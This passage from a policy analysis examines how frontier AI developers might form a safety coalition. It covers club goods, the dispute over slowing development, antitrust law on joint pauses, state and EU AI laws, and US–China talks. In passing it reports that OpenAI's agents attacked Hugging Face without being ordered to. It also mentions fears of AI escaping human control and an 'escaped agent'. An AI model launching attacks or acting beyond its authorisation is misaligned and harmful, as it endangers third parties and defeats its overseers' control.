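The founders would take a risk if they used up their whole lead. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download a model that is equally good at attacking. If the founders paused development until open-weight developers caught up, the next dangerous ability might appear first in a model that anyone could download, and defenders would have no time to prepare. The founders would do better to resume development before that point, or to use the pause to reach an agreement with the outsiders.

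OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer was well within any of these limits. A six-month pause might not be, which is one reason Amodei's proposal includes cooperation between countries as well as companies.

### What founders could offer or withhold

The founders would need fewer promises from outsiders if they had something that outsiders badly wanted. The table lists four candidates for such an AI club good.

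| Benefit | Value to an outsider | Harm to the founders if they withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and cloud access | High for a developer that rents, low for one that owns its chips | Lost income, but little added danger |
| Warnings about incidents and threats | High, because the same attack often works on several models | High, because an unprotected model can hurt everyone |
| Safety methods | Moderate, or close to zero for a sceptic | High, unless the method also improves the product |
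| Certification | High only if customers or insurers require it | Low if the outsider has failed a fair test |

Computing power is the strongest of these benefits, but most of the founders can't offer it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs. Google could favour members when it rents out chips, but an outsider could go to Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle instead. Even governments find it hard to deny chips to a determined buyer. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips subject to American export controls.

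The founders could instead restrict access to their own models. If distillation has helped outsiders keep up, losing that access would slow them down. But the founders make their money by selling access, and it is hard to distinguish a customer who is copying a model from one who is only using it heavily.

Warnings and safety methods have a different weakness, which Barrett pointed out in the case of climate treaties. Some economists had suggested that members should share new clean technology only with one another. Barrett objected that members would benefit if outsiders used the technology too, because outsiders would then pollute less. Withholding it would therefore hurt the members themselves, so outsiders had little reason to believe the threat.

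In the example of the eight developers, testing tools that cut the cost of caution from 10 to 3 made outsiders cautious even if they never joined. Each outsider's caution is worth 4 to every founder, so if the founders withhold the tools from an outsider that refuses to join, each of them gives up that 4. Once the outsider has refused, the founders are better off sharing the tools, and the outsider can predict this.

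Barrett's objection is convincing for anything that only makes a model safer, but weaker for knowledge that also makes a model more useful. A technique that gets AI agents to follow instructions reliably would prevent accidents, but it would also help an outsider win the founders' customers. The founders might reasonably decide that helping a careless rival compete was worse than leaving its agents unreliable. The objection also doesn't apply to computing power, since a careless developer with fewer chips is probably less dangerous.

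Certification avoids the problem, because denying a certificate to a developer that has failed a test doesn't reduce the public's protection. The certificate also gives customers information they want. Certification looks like the most promising club good for the founders to develop.

The value of a certificate from the Standards Authority is still uncertain. Its planners haven't decided whether it should test models itself as well as certify auditors. CAISI already does some of this work, but Li reports that some of the planners doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up. An outsider that can show its customers a good result from a government laboratory may not need a certificate from a body that its competitors founded.

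### The dispute over slowing down

Any of these benefits would have to attract developers who disagree about whether slowing down is worthwhile. In the simulation of climate clubs, halving the expected damage left little cooperation unless the club good was large.

In September, Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was growing more capable. Business Today reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, joined Altman and Musk in supporting his call for stronger safeguards. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the industry would have to create a standards body without relying on the American government to lead. The same month, Wallstreetcn reported that a researcher had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI would escape human control.

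Trump took the opposite view. According to Business Today, he dismissed the safety concerns as a "hoax", criticised the idea of guardrails and attacked Anthropic and OpenAI on social media for trying to slow AI down. He signed the White House Accord with six companies later that month, so he evidently doesn't object to voluntary promises from companies.

Huang disputes the size of the danger, so better evidence of it might change his mind. Zuckerberg has delayed a model over safety and objects mainly to common rules, so the same evidence might not change his.

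Existing evidence is compatible with both sides. AISI's tests show that models can carry out long attacks with little help, but AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders. The attack on Hugging Face was real, and nobody had ordered OpenAI's agents to carry it out, which supports Amodei. But Hugging Face fought it off, partly by using GLM-5.2. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports the argument of Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a criminal gang can.

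Opponents of slowing down can also cite the figures on outside rivals. If the founders can delay the frontier by only four to seven months, they may lose customers and gain little time. Supporters can answer that a few months is long enough to fix a known weakness, and that the founders can do this only while they still have a lead.

Most of these people have a financial interest in the position they take. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are ahead, and a slower race might keep them there. Nvidia sells more chips in a faster race, and Meta is trying to catch up. Musk is a partial exception because he supported Amodei even though xAI is behind, but Anthropic is now one of xAI's largest customers.

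One charge against the founders is that they want protection from competition. Li reports that people in the industry fear the Standards Authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers, who might have no part in writing its standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new body.

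The first evaluations would mostly spare outsiders, so the founders would at first be adding to their own costs, which counts against the charge. However, the Standards Authority would also set the threshold for which models need evaluation, and outsiders whose models improved could come under its standards and face tests the founders had already written.

A safety rule written in good faith could also shut out open-weight developers. A company that keeps its model private can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this, as AISI explains, and users can remove whatever safeguards it built in. A rule that required these measures for every dangerous model would in effect ban publishing the weights of such models. Founders might write that rule purely for safety or purely to protect their market share.

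Outsiders would have more reason to trust the rule if someone other than the founders set the threshold, based it on measured abilities and applied it to every model that reached it. The White House's voluntary review of AI models for hacking risk currently covers closed models but reportedly leaves out open-source ones.

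## Legal texts on cooperation among rivals and on compulsory rules

Competition law applies to agreements among rivals even when their motive is safety, and it treats an agreement to use the same safety test very differently from an agreement to delay. A founding coalition has to choose rules that the law allows or persuade a legislature to make its rules compulsory for everyone.

### How courts judge agreements among rivals

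Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts apply one of two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output are usually illegal per se, meaning that courts won't consider a justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

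The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses. They can collect the whole sum from any one member of the conspiracy, and that member has no right to make the others contribute. If a pause by four developers cost their customers $100 million, the smallest of the four could owe $300 million. In the example of the eight developers, the fourth gains only 1.5 by joining three founders when the club good is 2.5, so an expected legal cost above 1.5 would keep it out.

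Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Its examples include agreements that limit or control "technical development", which fairly describes a deal to slow down AI. The article exempts an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress (or improves production or distribution), gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the ban.

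| Agreement | United States | European Union | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing warnings about attacks and incidents | Rule of reason | Usually lawful without commercial secrets | Low |
| Setting common tests | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if open and voluntary | Low if open |
| Excluding non-members | Depends on market power and on what outsiders lose | Depends on market power and on what outsiders lose | Medium to high |
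| Delaying products together | Probably a limit on output, so illegal per se | Restricts technical development, so needs the exemption | High |

### Sharing warnings and writing tests

Developers can warn rivals that a certain prompt defeats a model's safeguards without revealing much about their business plans. Sharing projected release dates or prices reveals a lot, and Felstead thinks that exchanging such details could lead to collusion even without a formal agreement. Safety information can be hard to separate from business information when one developer tests another's unreleased model, because the tester learns what its competitor is about to sell. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models.

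The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Of the three kinds of information that members of the Frontier Model Forum share, reports of attempts to steal a model fit this exemption best, while findings that a model can help with biological weapons don't fit it at all. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that would exempt exchanges of information about any risk from frontier models. Such exemptions may not last, since Congress let the 2015 act lapse for six weeks in the autumn of 2025.

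Joint research has firmer protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the companies notify the government of their venture. Felstead thinks designing safety tests together would probably qualify. But the act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause.

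In 2004, Congress extended this protection to standards bodies whose process provides for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The extension protects the body itself but not the companies that take part in it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone wrote the tests for a Standards Authority, it would have trouble showing openness or balance, and the three companies could still face claims themselves.

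The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are similar. A standard normally raises no concern if anyone affected can help to write it, the procedure is transparent, everybody can use it on fair terms and nobody has to comply. The last condition is hard for a safety coalition to meet, because its standard does little unless members have to follow it. A compulsory standard isn't automatically illegal, but the coalition loses the presumption in its favour and may have to defend the standard's effects.

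### Delaying products together

Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and other developers then stop work on similar models. The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange this:

- If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement, so the risk is small.
- If they sign a contract to stop together, a court could treat it as a limit on output and condemn it per se.
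- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, promising to stop when the auditor reports a failure anywhere, the result may still work like a limit on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

OpenAI's charter contains a promise that falls between the first two arrangements. If a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without the other project's consent, but the project would presumably have to accept its help, and a court might treat that as an agreement.

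A joint pause may be illegal even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. On that reasoning, developers couldn't defend a pause by proving that it saved lives. They would have to show that it improved the market, perhaps by making customers confident enough to buy.

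European law leaves more room for such a defence. In 1999 the Commission exempted an agreement among makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing the least efficient models. It counted cleaner air and lower electricity bills as benefits. But in 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

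A promise to withhold any model that fails a safety test resembles the washing machine agreement, since members give up their worst products and still compete on the rest. A promise that nobody will train a more capable model before June looks more like the diesel cartel. The washing machine case is only a partial precedent for AI, however, because the buyers got their money back through lower bills, whereas much of the benefit of a safer model goes to people who never pay for it. It may therefore be hard to show that consumers received a fair share of the benefit.

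### Open doors and exclusive benefits

The Associated Press once forbade its members to sell news to outsiders and let members obstruct applications from competing newspapers. In 1945 the Supreme Court upheld an order against this arrangement, but the order allowed the agency to keep its news for members once it stopped discriminating against their competitors. By analogy, the founders of an AI coalition would face less legal risk in withholding a valuable benefit from outsiders if those outsiders could join on fair terms.

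In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed a manufacturer's complaint about certification to proceed. The manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had denied its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests influenced by its competitors, and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to customers who used the burner. If the Standards Authority refused to certify a model from Meta and the large cloud companies then refused to host it, Meta could bring a similar complaint.

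A club good attracts outsiders because they do worse without it, but the worse they do, the stronger their legal case if the founders exclude them. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to condemn a buying cooperative per se for expelling a shop, partly because nobody had shown that the cooperative controlled something its competitors needed. A coalition could therefore withhold a useful newsletter with little legal risk, but it would take a large risk by withholding most of the world's computing power.

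Founders can reduce the conflict by basing the benefit on a developer's conduct, much as the Montreal Protocol let non-members trade if they met its limits. Any developer that passed the tests would get the certificate, whether or not it had joined. The coalition could then no longer punish a careful developer for staying outside, but it hardly needs that power if its purpose is safety.

Open membership can also let the companies that a standard is meant to restrain take control of it. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that carries electrical wires, feared that an American fire safety code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic proposal, which narrowly lost. The Supreme Court let the steel companies' liability stand in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988). Founders of an AI coalition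 could admit everyone and still guard against packed meetings by giving each company one vote, or by leaving the tests to people who don't work for developers.

Openness also doesn't make every agreement legally safer, because a joint pause becomes more restrictive with each developer that joins. Federal guidelines from 2000 presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent research efforts remained outside it. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said there were "at least five" frontier developers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If there were exactly five, a coalition of three would leave only two outside and would not qualify for the presumption. The antitrust agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, so developers can no longer use them even as a rough guide.

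### The waiver and the lawsuit

Amodei saw the problem when he called for a slower pace in September. He wrote that the government should mediate talks between the developers, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI*. OpenAI held that no waiver was needed. This is probably right for warnings and shared tests, but an agreed slowdown would probably need one.

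Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) summarises their claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that subscribers therefore got less for their money.

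Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals within hours. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked governments to support a global slowdown of automated AI research.

The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026). Their lead lawyer argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. So the two sides disagree less about the danger than about who may decide how to respond to it.

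The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint has had to allege more than that competitors behaved alike. Altman did respond directly to Amodei, which helps the plaintiffs, but his one concrete promise was to admit independent evaluators. He named no speed, date or limit on capability. Google announced a new frontier model 18 days after the essay, which is hard to reconcile with an effective pact to hold back. Training could still have begun to slow without the public seeing it, and the plaintiffs would need the companies' internal records to find out.

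SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 16 November 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling doesn't decide whether the four companies made an illegal agreement, but the case shows other developers that they can be sued within a week of publicly endorsing a rival's safety plan.

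### What the White House can protect

The White House Accord came eleven days after the lawsuit. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's statement that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Four of the accord's commitments raise few antitrust problems because a company carries them out alone, for example by hiring an auditor. The signatories also agreed to meet and "establish standards and best practices", which is cooperation among rivals and carries the usual antitrust risks.

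The president's signature doesn't remove those risks. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials couldn't grant immunity that Congress hadn't authorised. The signatories might persuade federal agencies not to sue them, but customers could still sue.

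Developers that cooperate on safety can't count on antitrust agencies to hold back. Baasch told enforcers in March to be wary of intervening in AI, but the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has called the developers' safety campaign a strategy to lock out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary that shares his view. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement in advance and state whether it intends to challenge it. Such a review would be worth requesting for the Standards Authority, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

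Congress has already authorised one kind of waiver in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Companies have a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under such an agreement. The government used the section in 2020 so that companies could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The statute requires an official to chair the meetings at which companies draft the agreement, whereas Amodei wrote that the government wouldn't need to take part in the developers' talks. The attorney general must also find that a less anticompetitive agreement couldn't achieve the same purpose. A joint test for cyberattacks might meet these conditions more easily than an open-ended slowdown.

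### Laws that apply to outsiders

A legislature can avoid both the antitrust and free-rider problems by requiring every developer to take the same precautions. The table compares three laws that do this for some of the largest developers.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Those that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Under the stricter duties: evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep models secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | Duties in August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
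| California's SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, on a similar definition | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027, with registration from November 2026 |

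Illinois has also taken up frontier AI legislation. The recommendations Governor Newsom released in November would go further than SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure and does not authorize shutting down a model.

For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion in the EU but $1 million per violation in California. A developer that expected to earn several million dollars a day from an early release might choose to pay the California fine, though the publicity would also hurt it.

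The AI Act's duties on testing, security and labelling have counterparts in the earlier, voluntary White House commitments of 2023, which Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* summarises. This resemblance doesn't prove that the pledges led to the law, because the European Parliament had voted for rules on such models before the first White House ceremony.

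The link is clearer in California, where SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework that sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and explains what they will do when a model reaches one. Companies made a similar promise at Seoul. A Seoul signatory that never published a framework would now have to publish one if it grew enough to meet California's definition of a large developer.

A company must also follow the framework it has published, so breaking a promise can now bring a fine. But the company still chooses its own thresholds, and it may loosen them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law permits changes like Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. On outside testing, California asks for less than the White House did in 2023. A large developer must disclose how much outsiders took part in its risk assessment, but it doesn't have to involve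 any.

These laws apply to Meta whether or not it signs a code of practice, and the AI Act also applies to a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe. They are weaker against a developer that has no office or customers in Europe and publishes its weights elsewhere. A regulator could order European companies not to host the model but would struggle to collect a fine. Thresholds based on training operations also miss a developer that catches up using less computing power, unless the regulator can designate its model in some other way, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

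### Whether pledges prevent laws

Companies may make voluntary promises to persuade legislators that new laws are unnecessary. President Biden still issued an executive order in October 2023, after the White House commitments, that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California later adopted. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no comparable federal law replaced it.

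In California, pledges may have affected what the law requires more than whether it passed. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down. The law he signed a year later stays much closer to what leading developers were already doing. But companies had lobbied hard against the first bill, so their political influence may have mattered more than their voluntary frameworks.

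The accord could work in the same way at the national level. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". AI Central argues that the signatories would then in effect have written the rules and would already comply with them, while smaller competitors would pay the full cost of catching up. It also notes that several signatories had called for binding oversight that month, and that the accord asks for less. Zuckerberg drafted the accord, so it may reflect the rules Meta would accept more than what Anthropic or OpenAI wanted.

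Federal law could also replace stricter state rules. In March 2026 the White House gave Congress a list of priorities that included pre-emption, by which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) found the list short on details and expected that turning it into law would take a great deal of work. If Congress made the accord compulsory and overrode the states, the coalition would grow from six members to every frontier developer in the country, but those developers might have weaker duties than they have in California.

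### Agreements between states

American competition law and safety statutes have limited effect on a developer in Beijing. An agreement between national governments could help because each can order its own companies to pause, and companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring with their rivals. Governments started or announced three such efforts in the autumn of 2026.

The September statement by 21 countries and the European Union calls for stronger human control over the most advanced AI but does not itself place a duty on any company. If the signatories wrote a common requirement into their own laws, developers would have to meet it to sell in all those countries, which is the club good that LaForge and Orr proposed for middle powers. The EU has a head start because it already has a law and a regulator, and its partners could accept the same test results instead of designing their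 own tests.

Britain's plan for its G20 presidency would bring in more of the countries that host frontier developers, since the United States, China, France, Canada and South Korea are all members. But the G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant government could weaken the text, and its declarations aren't legally binding. A British "coalition of the willing" could start without the reluctant governments, but it would then have to give them a reason to follow. G20 leaders won't meet until November 2027, and any test written this year would probably be out of date by then. They would do better to agree on who writes the tests and how quickly the writers can change them.

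The dialogue between the United States and China has the fewest parties and could add the most. Axios reported that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Express Tribune reported that China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Without having to limit what their developers build, the two governments could use the incident channel to warn each other about an escaped agent or a stolen model, so that neither mistakes a resulting attack for a hostile act by the other.

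If the talks produced such a limit, American developers could slow down for longer, because their closest Chinese rivals would be slowing down too. Each government would need a way to check the other's data centres, which outsiders can't yet do reliably even for a single company. The two countries could begin with a promise that is easier to verify, such as requiring an agreed set of tests before any developer publishes a model's weights. That promise would cover Zhipu, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which no coalition of American companies has managed to recruit.
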